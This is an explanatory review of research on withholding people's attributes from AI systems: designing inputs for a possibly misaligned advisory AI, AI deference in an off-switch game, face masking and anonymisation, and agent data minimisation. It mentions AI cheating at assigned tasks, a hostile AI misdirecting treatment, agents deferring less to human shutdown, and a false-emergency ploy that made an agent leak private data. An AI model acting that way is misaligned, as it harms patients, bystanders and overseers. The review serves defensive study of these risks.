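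The designer's third option, which Fudenberg and Liang call the hedge point, is to reveal an attribute that isolates just under 20% of people. To get everyone else treated, a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That is slightly more than 40% of the population, which contradicts the known total. The AI can therefore direct treatment only to the small group, so the payoff lies between about −0.2 and +0.2. The expected payoff is 0.2(1 − m) − 0.2m, or 0.2 − 0.4m, which is positive when m is below one half and higher than 0.4 − m when m is above one third.

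| What the designer reveals | Payoff if the AI is aligned | Payoff if the AI is misaligned | Best choice when m is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that splits people 40/60 | +0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that isolates just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No attribute | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

These thresholds agree with the paper's general theorem. When the share p of people who need treatment is between one third and one half, the line from the hedge point to full trust has a slope of (1 − 3p)/p, which is −0.5 when p is 0.4. The designer should then switch where m/(1 − m) equals 0.5, which happens at m = 1/3. The switch to revealing nothing comes at m = 1/2 for every p.

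An attribute that isolates an in-between share is a poor choice. If it isolates 30% of people, a hostile AI can have the other 70% treated. Then 60% of the whole population would receive treatment they don't need and 10% would receive treatment they need, for a payoff of −0.5. (One example in the paper implies −0.7, but the paper's worst-case formula gives −0.5.) The best case is +0.3. A designer who chose between the hedge point and the 40/60 attribute by coin toss would have the same best case and a better worst case, −0.4.

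When p is below one third, there is no hedge point. Revealing an attribute that isolates a share q, up to p, has an expected payoff of q(1 − 2m). The designer should make q as large as possible if m is below one half, and reveal nothing if it is above one half. The 1% attribute is therefore never the unique best choice for a designer who only maximises expected payoff, but it suits one with a fixed limit on harm. For example, if 30% of patients need treatment and a hospital will accept mistreating at most 10%, it can reveal an attribute that picks out one cluster of 10%, or several rarer clusters totalling 10%.

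The right amount of trust in an AI usually differs among a hospital's patient groups. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 65% of one subgroup of heart patients and 52% of another need a procedure called ablation. Doctors would treat everyone in both subgroups by default, so the AI mainly influences whom they leave out. By the paper's formula, the designer starts hedging in the 65% subgroup when m reaches 12.5%, by letting the AI distinguish at most 30% of those patients. Hedging in the 52% subgroup starts later, when m reaches about 48%, because it lets the AI distinguish only 4% of those patients and gives up almost all of its usefulness. At 50%, the designer stops giving the AI attributes for either subgroup.

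### Identify the sure cases and pool the rest

In practice, a doctor often knows something about how strongly an attribute might predict need, whereas the designer so far has known nothing. For example, certain patterns of irregular heartbeat might be strong evidence that a patient needs an ablation, while no pattern is strong evidence that a patient doesn't. Fudenberg and Liang therefore also let the designer pick an attribute based on how far it could raise or lower the probability of need.

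If at most one third of people need treatment, the best choice under partial trust is an attribute that can show that some people certainly need treatment but cannot show that anyone certainly doesn't. Everyone not identified as needing treatment stays in one pool, which still includes some people who need it.

For the population in which 25% need treatment, with m set to one half, the paper's formulas give an attribute that isolates about 13% of people and leaves a pool in which about 13% need treatment. If all goes well, everyone in the isolated group needs treatment and the payoff is about +0.134. If all goes badly, the AI claims that everyone in the isolated group needs treatment when only 13% of them do. The payoff is then about −0.098, a loss smaller than the possible gain because the treatment still helps a few of them. The average is a small gain of +0.018, whereas the earlier attributes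 had an expected payoff of exactly zero at the same level of trust.

A hostile AI does most damage if it can direct treatment to people who certainly don't need it, and this kind of attribute never lets it identify them. The attribute also makes an aligned AI less effective, because some patients in the pool go without treatment they need. With 25% in need, revealing this kind of attribute is best when m, the probability that the AI is misaligned, is between 37.5% and about 67%. Below that range the designer should reveal the most informative attribute, and above it nothing. A designer might therefore reveal something even to an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned. The result does not apply to the population in which 40% need treatment, because that share is above one third.

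### From patients to bystanders

Fudenberg and Liang do not discuss bystanders, so any application to them is an extrapolation. For example, a small detector in a pair of smart glasses could tell the assistant when someone nearby has collapsed and describe everyone else only as "a person". The assistant could then treat a few people differently, when they almost certainly need help. If it received the age, sex and apparent health of everyone on the street, it could sort all of them by those attributes.

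The analogy fails in several ways, one of which is that the model assumes every mistreated patient suffers the same harm. A flag for collapsed people picks out those least able to protect themselves, and a hostile system could do more harm to one of them than to a hundred healthy passers-by. Limiting how many people the system can single out does not limit the total harm if those people are the most vulnerable. A designer should consider what a hostile system could do to the people an attribute identifies, as well as how rare they are.

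The limit also depends on the designer knowing the base rate and on someone checking the AI's reports against it. A hospital may have such figures from past trials, but probably nobody knows what share of people on a given street need help. The AI in the model also only gives advice, and a person or a fixed rule makes the decision. In contrast, an agent that can send messages or spend money can do harm without persuading anyone.

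Residual inference is also a problem because the model's limit applies to the groups the AI can tell apart by any means. If the assistant receives the original video along with the flag, it can distinguish everyone in the video, so the flag doesn't limit anything.

The paper notes that it leaves out partial alignment and repeated decisions. Over repeated decisions, a hospital would notice that the patients it treated were not improving, so the paper's model may overstate how long a lie would last. But a partly aligned system might be harder to catch than a saboteur, because most of its advice would be good. The misbehaviour the paper cites from real AI systems, such as cheating at an assigned task, also looks more like partial alignment than sabotage.

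### When the model builder cares only about accuracy

The organisation building a model often has narrower goals than its regulator, even when neither is hostile. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) study this conflict in *Algorithm Design*. A hospital or bank builds the algorithm and wants as few errors as possible. A designer, such as a regulator, controls its inputs and also cares about the gap in error rates between two groups, Red and Blue. The designer may delete inputs, coarsen them or add noise.

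The paper allows for many views about fairness. It assumes only that every designer prefers one outcome to another if neither group has more errors, the gap between the groups is no larger, and at least one of these three measures is better. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of feasible outcomes that no other feasible outcome beats in this way. A designer who wants the fewest errors overall will choose a different point from one who wants the smallest gap, but both points will be on the frontier.

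The shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced. The definition compares the two groups' error rates under two rules, the one that makes the fewest errors for Red people and the one that makes the fewest for Blue people. The inputs are strictly group-balanced if each group has the lower error rate under its own best rule. They are group-skewed if one group does better, or at least no worse, even under the rule that is best for the other. Exact ties under both rules count as balanced, but not strictly. Skew can arise, for example, if a clinic has more accurate records for its richer patients.

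Liang and colleagues prove that if inputs are strictly group-balanced, banning group identity is worse for every designer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best rule for Red people gives Reds a 10% error rate and Blues 30%, and the best rule for Blue people gives the reverse. Without group identity, the algorithm has to use one rule for everyone or mix the two, and an even mix gives both groups 20%. With group identity, it can apply the right rule to each group and give both 10%. There is then no gap between the groups, and compared with any option under the ban, at least one group does better and neither does worse, so no designer has a reason to prefer the ban.

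Inputs can also be skewed so that Reds have lower error rates than Blues under either group's best rule. For example, the best rule for Reds might give error rates of 10% for Reds and 30% for Blues, while the best rule for Blues gives 12% and 25%. Using group identity would reduce the error rates to 10% and 25%. Compared with the best rule for Blues, this helps Reds, does nothing for Blues and widens the gap from 13 points to 15. A designer who likes 12% and 25% best loses nothing from a ban on using group identity. The published abstract of *Algorithm Design* (2026) states the main result, that such a ban is strictly worse when inputs are not group-skewed.

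It is uncertain how often real inputs meet the condition. The paper tests two sets of health records. Neither is strictly balanced, so the theorem doesn't show that a ban would be worse for every designer in either case. In a hospital's data on 48,784 patients, the model fitted to Black patients misclassified about 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of white patients, while the model fitted to white patients misclassified about 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. Those inputs are skewed towards white patients, who had the lower error rate under both models. In about 100,000 records of diabetes patients, men and women had almost identical error rates of about 39% under both models. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) has since provided statistical tests that designers can apply to a finite sample of their own data to assess whether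 excluding an input is optimal.

### Using an attribute without passing it on

The theorem against bans compares the best a designer can do with group identity to the best they can do without it. A designer who has group identity may still do better by using it to prepare the other inputs and then withholding it from the model, so the theorem does not imply that the model should receive a field marked "Red" or "Blue".

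Liang and colleagues give an example with two groups, Reds and Blues, in which half of each group needs treatment. A test is always right for Reds but right only 60% of the time for Blues. With no test, both groups have a 50% error rate. If a hospital that aims for accuracy gets the test results, the error rate falls to 0% for Reds and 40% for Blues. A designer who cares mainly about the gap between the groups would rather ban the test and keep both at 50%, even though that makes both groups worse off.

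If the designer knows each patient's group, they can add noise to the Red patients' results until those are also right only 60% of the time. Both groups then have a 40% error rate, which is better for everyone than the ban and leaves no gap. The hospital never needs to learn who is Red. More generally, the paper proves that once designers can use group identity, every designer does worse by completely banning any other input that would change some decisions in both groups. Adding noise to that input may still help.

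Coarsening has been used in admissions. Liang and colleagues note that in 1997, administrators at UC Berkeley grouped applicants' law school test scores into intervals before passing them to the admissions committee, as part of an effort to influence its policy.

Most designers would hesitate to make one group's medical tests less accurate on purpose. In the paper's model, a designer would prefer this only if they put more weight on the gap than on the better-off group's accuracy. Other designers would give the hospital all the information. Courts might well object to the process as a whole, because two patients who differed only in their group could receive different treatment, even though the algorithm would not use group identity. The designer would also have to hold data on everyone's group, which brings duties and privacy risks.

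The model doesn't account for the harm of losing privacy, and it assumes that the designer knows the builder's aims and how inputs relate to outcomes. It also measures fairness by the gap in error rates, a measure that an applicant who objects to any use of their ethnicity might reject. The theorem can't settle the empirical question of whether real systems discriminate less without attributes like ethnicity.

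The paper is more favourable to revealing group identity than Fudenberg and Liang's work might suggest, mainly because the party receiving the information wants accurate decisions. It also finds that revealing something about group identity can still be best when the builder is biased against one group, if the bias is not too extreme. A designer therefore has to judge how far the system's goal differs from their own before deciding what to withhold.

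### When better information makes an AI defer less

A designer might also withhold information hoping that the AI will ask a person more often. A system that doesn't know whether a bystander is a child, for example, might check with the user before acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that this approach can fail even if the AI and the human have identical goals.

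In Garber and colleagues' game, the AI can act at once, shut itself down, or wait and let the human approve the action or switch it off. In the 2017 version of the game, the human knew everything the AI knew, and the AI never had a reason to avoid the off switch. In Garber and colleagues' version, each side can know things the other doesn't.

One of their examples concerns a program that deletes files. The human's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. The AI sees the code type and the human sees something about the version. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

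| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the AI to always wait. The human approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human can now see the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A code without asking and to wait only if the code is type B. The human can then infer from a request that the code is type B, and so refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. If the AI always waited, a request would reveal nothing about the code, and the best possible average would be 7/6. So a better-informed human gets a better result on average, but the AI asks less often and sometimes runs code that the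 human would have wanted to stop.

Garber and colleagues also prove that in some games, giving the AI less information makes it defer less. Deference is predictable only at two extremes. If everything the AI observes is redundant given what the human observes, always waiting for the human is among the best plans. If the human's observations are redundant given the AI's, the AI never needs to wait. Between these extremes, removing an attribute could make the AI defer more or less, so a designer who withholds one to encourage an AI to ask for help should test whether withholding it has that effect.

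Within this game, more information never lowers the best payoff the two sides can reach together, much as in Good's theorem. But if the human doesn't account for what a request reveals, giving them more information can lower the payoff. Less deference to the human also matters if the payoff leaves out something people care about, such as a bystander's privacy, because the human then has fewer chances to step in.

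Garber and colleagues prove that such games exist but leave open how often they occur in practice. Their game lasts one round, answering takes the human no time or effort, and both sides share a single payoff. A real assistant that asked about every passer-by would soon annoy its user, who might start approving everything without looking.

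## Removing people's attributes from camera and robot data

A camera records every visible attribute of a person at once, so a designer who wants to withhold some of them has to choose where between the lens and the model to remove them. Removing an attribute earlier leaves fewer components that could leak it, but makes it harder to keep the information the task needs.

*Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 papers on software that recognises what people in a video are doing, such as falling or cooking, while hiding who they are. It sorts the methods by stage. Input methods change the sensor or the raw frames, representation methods change the features that a neural network computes from the frames, and model methods change the network's training or structure. Output methods change only what the system reports, so they don't strictly withhold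 anything from the system.

Most of the choices for a camera or a robot come before the model:

| Step | What it removes | What stays | Whom people must trust | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling optics | Fine appearance | Movement, rough shape | The camera's maker | No sharp original exists, but a trained model may approximate one |
| Very low resolution | Detail of distant faces | Posture, clothing colour, setting | The maker, or the software that shrinks the image | The same |
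| Depth sensor | Colour, skin tone | Height, build, gait | The sensor's maker | No, but traits may be inferable |
| Blurred face | Some facial detail | Body, clothing, setting | Whoever runs the blurring software | Sometimes |
| Black mask over the face | The whole face | Body, clothing, setting | Whoever runs the masking software | Not from the masked image, but the device may keep the original |
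| Skeleton | All appearance | Posture, proportions, gait | Whoever runs the device | Not the appearance, but gait may identify the person |
| Text summary | Whatever the text omits | Whatever it mentions | Whoever runs the model that writes it | No |

### Sensors that record less

A camera can scramble an image before its sensor records anything. In coded-aperture imaging, a patterned mask inside the camera mixes the incoming light so that movement remains detectable but appearance is hard to make out. No sharp picture exists for a hacker to steal. A neural network trained on pairs of scrambled and ordinary pictures might still produce a recognisable face, and Ul Amin and colleagues found that few papers on input methods test for this.

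Reducing video resolution takes fewer resources, but how well it hides people depends on their distance from the camera. Many of the surveyed systems shrink video to 112 × 112 pixels. This obscures someone across a street but does little to hide someone whose face fills the frame, because standard face recognisers work on crops of about that size.

A depth sensor measures distance instead of colour, which suits the delivery robot that should slow down near children. The robot can detect a small, fast-moving figure without recording skin tone or much of the face. In one study covered by the survey, activity recognition from depth alone kept 90–95% of the accuracy of ordinary colour video. However, the figure's height shows that it is a child, so a depth sensor would be a poor choice for withholding age.

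In *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report*, Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a camera that China Telecom is developing for places such as restrooms and hospital wards. They argue that thermal and time-of-flight sensors miss the texture needed to identify smoking or a minor scuffle. Event cameras, which record only changes in brightness, are also not guaranteed to prevent someone from reconstructing the picture.

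### Blurring and masking

In one surveyed study, moderate face blurring preserved 85–90% accuracy in recognising actions, which makes sense because most actions involve the whole body. But blurring protects identity only weakly. In *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) blurred photographs of celebrities and found that face recognisers could still re-identify 42.1% of them. A recogniser trained on pairs of original and blurred faces re-identified 58.6%.

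A solid black mask is safer than blurring because it leaves no facial pixels to sharpen. *BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) uses masks for this reason. Both methods leave a face visible if the detector misses it, and both need software that receives the original image first. The maker could remove that software in an update.

Masking a face also leaves many traits visible. If a woman in a headscarf walks out of a fertility clinic, a black rectangle over her face makes her harder to identify, but the headscarf and the clinic's sign are still visible.

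### Skeletons, maps and sentences

A device can also keep the image and send only a description of it. Pose-estimation software reduces each person to a stick figure by locating the joints. Ul Amin and colleagues consider this and depth sensing the best compromise where they are practical, with 85–95% accuracy in recognizing actions. Stick figures still carry information about people, and one surveyed team had to alter them further to hide gender. Another team found that gait-recognition software identified everyone from their silhouettes until the team deformed the outlines, which reduced the rate to 1.57%.

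A robot could send a map marking only where obstacles and people are. This leaves out appearance, although even a floor plan can reveal something about a household.

Song and colleagues' earlier camera sent no pictures, only one-sentence alerts such as "Detected suspected fighting behavior". After an incident, managers could not tell who had pushed whom or whether it was a fight at all. To show more of what happened, version 2.0 locates each person's joints, erases every pixel belonging to a person, and sends the joint positions, the emptied background and a numerical encoding of the scene with stick figures drawn in. Software in the cloud turns these into an animation.

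Song and colleagues say that reconstructing the original is mathematically impossible, but they offer neither a proof nor an experiment. The erased pixels may well be unrecoverable, but identification is harder to rule out, because the system follows each person from frame to frame and so transmits their gait. A manager who knows who was on shift might be able to identify someone from even less information.

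Encryption works differently because it is designed to let someone recover the data. A server can sometimes analyse encrypted video without decrypting it, though this takes a lot of computation. Encryption then protects bystanders from the server's operator, but whoever holds the key can still restore every face.

### How much accuracy the network methods cost

If only ordinary video is available, a designer can train a network to discard attributes. The usual technique trains an encoder, which turns video into features, alongside two other networks. One recognises the action from those features, and the other predicts attributes such as gender. Training adjusts the encoder to make the action recogniser more accurate and the attribute predictor less accurate. A weight, λ, sets how much action-recognition accuracy to give up for privacy.

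Ul Amin and colleagues report 70–85% action accuracy for these methods. In a leading example from 2022, the attribute predictor's score fell from about 0.9 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The survey gives two versions of the resulting fall in action accuracy, from 98% to 84% and from 84% to about 70%, a loss of 14 percentage points in either case.

The survey also covers differentially private training, which adds noise while the model learns so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular person's video was in the training data. Accuracy fell from 98% to 76% under a loose privacy guarantee (ε = 5) and to about 45% under a strict one (ε = 1). The method protects people whose videos trained the model, so it does little for a bystander now in front of the camera.

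These figures come from different datasets and tests, so a ranking based on them is rough. The privacy results are probably too favourable, because twenty of the papers tested only against naive attackers, and three tested against attackers who adapted to the defence.

### Deciding who is a bystander

Camera glasses that mask everyone are of little use for talking to a friend, but a system that masks only bystanders has to work out which people are bystanders.

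In *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks* (2020), Hasan, Crandall and colleagues tried to identify bystanders from the photograph alone. They defined a subject as someone important to the photo's meaning, such as someone the photographer meant to capture, and a bystander as anyone else. Volunteers labelled people in thousands of pictures. All three raters agreed on the label in only 34% of cases, so it is often unclear whether someone is a subject or a bystander.

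A classifier given only the cropped picture of each person was right 66% of the time. The best model reached 85%. It first estimated whether the person was posing, whether someone else could replace them without changing the photo's meaning, and whether the photographer meant to include them. It then combined these estimates with the person's size in the frame. Accuracy was 93% when the raters were unanimous and 80% when only two-thirds agreed.

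These cues work better for holiday photos than for camera glasses, because people seldom pose for the glasses and the wearer doesn't compose a shot. Corbett and colleagues give the example of a nurse whose headset recognises a patient's face and displays their medical record. A relative sitting beside the patient and looking at the nurse would resemble a subject, so the headset might display the relative's record too.

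Their system, BystandAR, instead relies on the wearer's behaviour, tracking where they look and whether they are speaking. It runs entirely on a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset and initially treats every face as a bystander's. It reclassifies a face as a subject's if the wearer has looked at it for at least 25% of the time since the system detected it, or for 15% while also speaking. The system uses this history because people's eyes wander, and a single glance would otherwise unmask a stranger. It masks the remaining faces before any app receives the image.

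In tests with 16 participants, BystandAR masked 98.14% of bystanders' faces and left 96.27% of subjects' faces visible. With stricter thresholds of 50% and 30%, it masked 99.32% of bystanders' faces but left only 93.63% of subjects' faces visible. When the system mistakes a subject for a bystander, the nurse doesn't get the record. The opposite mistake exposes a stranger, and may be more serious than it looks from the percentages. The headset processed about 53 frames per second, so an error rate of 1.86% would expose a bystander's face about once a second if the errors were evenly spread. The errors probably come in clusters, but a face recogniser may need only one good frame to identify someone.

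BystandAR's rule also fails when the wearer is malicious. Corbett and colleagues designed it to stop malicious apps, and it relies on wearers looking mostly at the people they are talking to. If a stalker stares at a stranger on a train, the rule will classify the stranger as a subject.

In *BLINDSPOT* (2025), bystanders instead signal to the camera whether they want their faces blurred, and the device complies before it stores or sends the video. Some versions need a cheap LED emitter or a more expensive radio tag. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) reports an 85% detection rate for LED signals in controlled tests, though results depended on lighting, distance and movement. An attacker might also impersonate a bystander and change that person's setting. The burden of signaling falls on bystanders, who may not know there is a camera nearby.

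Automatic masking removes that burden, but *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that bystanders can't tell whether they have been masked. From across the street, the glasses look the same whether or not they mask strangers.

### Letting the question decide what to send

A system can avoid classifying people by determining what information the current task needs. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (Zaree, Katevas and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to questions about photographs. Its system, QGVM, runs on a device the user trusts and edits each picture before a cloud vision-language model receives it.

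Suppose the picture shows a man in a green jacket at a conference, with a name badge on his chest and other people behind him. The user asks what colour the jacket is. QGVM then works through four stages.

1. **Grounding.** An object detector takes the question as its prompt and draws boxes around what the question mentions, here the jacket. It discards any box that covers more than half the picture and keeps at most ten.
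2. **Inventory.** Other detectors list everything sensitive in the picture, whatever the question. They look for faces, licence plates, text, screens, documents, tattoos, medical labels and signs that give away a location. They search enlarged sections of the picture for small faces, and read any text they find.
3. **Necessity.** QGVM decides which listed items the cloud model needs, in three steps.
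   - **Type.** A small language model receives only the question, and judges for each of the eight types whether answering requires it. QGVM turns the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" into a score between 0 and 1. A type counts as needed above 0.2, or above 0.03 for text, because hiding text too readily would ruin questions about reading.
   - **Instance.** An item of a needed type stays if at least half of it lies inside a grounding box. A question about one man's badge therefore needn't reveal everyone else's. If no item qualifies, QGVM enlarges the boxes and then, if necessary, picks the nearest item. If grounding found nothing, every item of the needed type stays.
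   - **Text.** If the score for text is above 0.2, QGVM keeps all the text in the selected region. Between 0.03 and 0.2, the language model judges each piece of text separately, and QGVM keeps at least the best-scoring piece.
4. **Mask.** QGVM blacks out the background, unless the question contains a word such as "room" or "street" that suggests it concerns the whole scene. It then goes through the sensitive items from largest to smallest, blacking out or restoring each one. A face can therefore disappear from a visible body, and a line of text can reappear in a hidden document.

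The result is I′(x) = V(x) · I(x), where I(x) is the original pixel at position x and V(x) is 1 to keep the pixel or 0 to black it out. The cloud model receives this picture, the question and a note that the black areas are deliberate. For the jacket question, the picture should show a green jacket with a black patch where the badge was. If the user asks for the name on the badge instead, the name should stay visible, but the face should still be blacked out.

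QGVM either leaves a face fully visible or blacks it out, so it cannot separate identity from traits. Its single face category covers identity, expression, gaze and age. If the user asks whether a man in the image looks under thirty, QGVM should send his whole face, which is also what a face recogniser needs.

It also takes the user's purpose as given. Answering "Who is this?" requires the face, and Zaree and colleagues treat whether that disclosure is authorised as outside their scope. The legal principle of data minimisation has the same gap when the company defines the purpose.

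### What QGVM achieved

Zaree and colleagues tested QGVM with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on two sets of photographs. DoxBench has 256 questions about 149 pictures, and Scene-Privacy has 186 questions about 65. They compared QGVM with other methods, including a filter that hides every sensitive item regardless of the question, a crop that uses only QGVM's grounding boxes, and PGP, an existing method that keeps the parts of an image relevant to the question. They rebuilt PGP from its published description, so their version may differ from the original.

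| Result (%) | No protection | Hide every sensitive item | Crop | PGP | QGVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, DoxBench, Opus 5.5 | 82.2 | 40.6 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| Correct answers, DoxBench, Sol | 82.6 | 41.7 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 85.3 |
| Correct answers, Scene-Privacy, Opus 5.5 | 91.1 | 28.9 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| Correct answers, Scene-Privacy, Sol | 86.7 | 30.4 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
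| Unneeded faces re-identified | 98.9 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 27.7 | 4.5 |
| Unneeded private text recovered | 80.2 | 10.0 | 45.8 | 29.0 | 23.3 |
| Photo located within 1 km, Sol | 25.7 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| Photo located within 25 km, Sol | 35.3 | 15.8 | 18.9 | 16.8 | 15.4 |
| Photo located within 25 km, Opus 5.5 | 58.3 | 23.0 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| Correct switching when the question changes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 51.3 | 69.6 |

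QGVM's most impressive result is for faces, where it cut re-identification from 98.9% to 4.5%, while PGP left it at 27.7%. Cropping left it at 57.4%, because a crop around a person usually includes their face. The filter that hides everything exposed no faces, but the cloud models then answered most questions wrongly.

A simpler approach also did worse. When Zaree and colleagues asked a local vision-language model to choose what to hide, 47.1% of unneeded faces remained identifiable. The figure was 21.5% when they replaced QGVM's staged decisions with one yes-or-no question per item.

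With QGVM, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on DoxBench and 4.6 on Scene-Privacy. Sol's accuracy barely fell on Scene-Privacy and rose by 2.7 points on DoxBench. That gain is too small to be strong evidence of an improvement, and the note may have contributed to it, since only protected pictures came with one. Leaving out the note lowered a smaller local model's accuracy with QGVM on DoxBench from 67.9% to 54.9%.

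Location was harder to hide. The same cloud models acted as attackers and were separately asked to estimate each photo's coordinates. Opus 5.5 placed 34.2% of QGVM's pictures within 25 km of their true location, slightly more than with the simple crop, though the difference was not statistically significant. Road markings or a style of building can reveal the region even after QGVM has hidden every sign.

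The switching test comes closest to measuring what QGVM is for. It pairs two questions about the same picture, one that needs a particular item and one that doesn't. The system succeeds only if the item is recoverable for the first question and hidden for the second. Leaving the picture unprotected always fails, and so does hiding everything. QGVM succeeded in 69.6% of 99 pairs and PGP in 51.3%. However, the pairs came from only 34 pictures, and the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.055). QGVM kept 97.1% of the needed items and hid 71.8% of the unneeded ones, so most of its failures came from revealing items it should have hidden.

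On another set of photographs, taken by people with visual impairments, the failures were often the opposite kind. When a question required reading private text, such as a label, a local model gave the same answer as for the original picture in only 56.8% of cases with QGVM, against 70.0% with PGP. In most of the reading failures that Zaree and colleagues examined, QGVM had misjudged what was necessary. Such failures are a serious drawback in an assistant meant to help blind people read. But PGP exposed more than twice as much private text as QGVM when the question did not require it, 33.9% against 15.3%.

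Other limits affect how far these results apply to a product. Another AI model graded the answers, and the researchers did not check its grades directly against human ones. QGVM's preprocessing took a median of 1.11 seconds per picture on a server graphics card, so glasses would probably have to send the work to a phone or a trusted computer. QGVM also has no formal guarantee. It cannot protect an item its detectors miss. It also treats each question separately, so a company that kept every version of a picture could combine what successive questions had revealed.

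### Replacing a face with a synthetic one

Covering a face with a black rectangle hides where the person is looking and whether they are smiling. Cheng and colleagues keep that information by giving the person a different face. Their encoder splits a face into an identity code, for features such as bone structure and eye shape, and an attribute code, for features such as pose, expression, gaze and lighting. The system replaces the identity code with one from a gallery of other people, after checking that the two are different enough. An image generator then combines the new identity with the original attributes.

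In Cheng and colleagues' tests on celebrity photographs, face recognisers re-identified 2.8% of the synthetic faces, compared with 99.4% of the originals and 42.1% of the blurred faces. A vision-language model correctly answered 85.4% of questions about the pictures with synthetic faces, compared with 88.2% for the originals and 49.3% for the blurred versions. The method took about 42 milliseconds per image. A recogniser trained on pairs of original and synthetic faces re-identified 7.9%, which is still low but casts some doubt on their claim of permanent protection.

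How the system is trained greatly affects re-identification, which rose to 19.4% when Cheng and colleagues trained it to fool one face recogniser instead of three. A synthetic face can look like a different person to a human viewer while some software still matches it to the original.

This method hides identity but deliberately keeps certain traits, so it suits a museum guide that needs to follow a visitor's gaze but not identify them. It would be a poor way to withhold health information from a model that might infer pain from an expression. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether apparent age, sex or ethnicity survives the change. The model still receives any of these traits that survive. Any that change give it false information, whereas a black mask makes it obvious that something is missing. For example, a safety rule for children could fail because the replacement face looks like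 an adult's.

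## Limiting what a language model reads, represents and says about other people

An assistant with access to its user's inbox, calendar and files can read about hundreds of people who never dealt with it, such as a colleague who emailed to explain her sick leave. A designer can limit this by restricting what the language model reads, altering the numbers it computes from what it has read, or training it not to state certain things, but only the first keeps a person's attributes out of the model.

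### Giving an agent only the fields it needs

Ordinary software can sometimes limit what a language model reads about other people. If a scheduling agent requests a colleague's free times, the calendar software can return "busy, 2 to 3 pm" instead of "oncology appointment, 2 to 3 pm". This works when the data is divided into fields and someone can list in advance which fields each task needs. A general assistant does too many different tasks for such a list to be practical, so researchers have tried having a language model write one for each task.

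An early design came from Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*. It protects the user's own data from whoever the agent is talking to, but a designer could hold back other people's data in the same way. It works as follows:

1. The user states a task, such as booking a table, before the agent has any contact with the restaurant.
2. A language model called the minimiser receives the task, a general privacy instruction and the user's profile. It goes through the fields and decides, with a brief reason, whether sharing each one suits the task.
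3. The minimiser copies the permitted fields, perhaps a name, a phone number and any allergies, into a smaller profile.
4. A second language model talks to the restaurant. It receives the task and the smaller profile but not the full one.
5. If the restaurant asks for something that isn't there, the request goes to the user, who can approve or refuse it.

The separation matters because people can persuade language models to disclose private information. In one test, the outside party invented an emergency to justify disclosure. An ordinary agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra, which held the full profile, protected 94.4% of the private information when the questions were plain but only 45.2% when they came with the false emergency. AirGapAgent protected 97.2% and 96.7% in the same two conditions. Its second model may have been just as easy to mislead, but it had little private information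 to reveal, and nothing the outside party wrote could reach the minimiser.

The minimiser sometimes dropped a field the task needed. With plain questions, the share of appropriate requests that the agent answered correctly fell from 98.9% to 88.7%. The minimiser also kept some fields it should have dropped. In a harder version of the test, with 26 fields and eight tasks, it left out 90% of the private information on average. When these fields were private, it always left out ethnicity and religion, but left out gender only 73% of the time and age only 50% of the time. The second model could also guess some missing fields, because an email address of the form firstname.lastname suggests a name, a gender and often an ethnicity.

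The minimiser works better when the user describes the task precisely. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the general area, such as health or scheduling, it left out 56.9% of private information, compared with 89.6% when the task was described more precisely. A request like "deal with my inbox" gives a minimiser very little information for deciding what to leave out.

### What agents disclose when they can read everything

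The AirGapAgent profiles were tidy lists, whereas a real email may mention a meeting time and someone's divorce in the same paragraph. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on material more like this, using 246 tasks set in working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. Each task came with a chat, email or note containing both information the agent needed and sensitive information it didn't. In one task, the agent had to comment on a piece of code after reading a conversation between co-workers, and its public comment also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

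An agent based on GPT-4o leaked sensitive information in 36.2% of the tasks and completed 45.5%. Most leaks came from writing long texts. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An agent that fills in a short form probably has fewer chances to leak than one that composes a message.

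The study also compared models' answers about privacy with their behavior as agents. When asked directly whether sharing the sensitive information was acceptable, GPT-4o answered correctly 91.5% of the time, but as an agent it avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks. The paper makes this gap look larger and more common across models than it is, because its comparison appears to list the agents' task success rates instead of their privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the paper's main results, the gap nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and the two Llama models did slightly better as agents than when answering questions.

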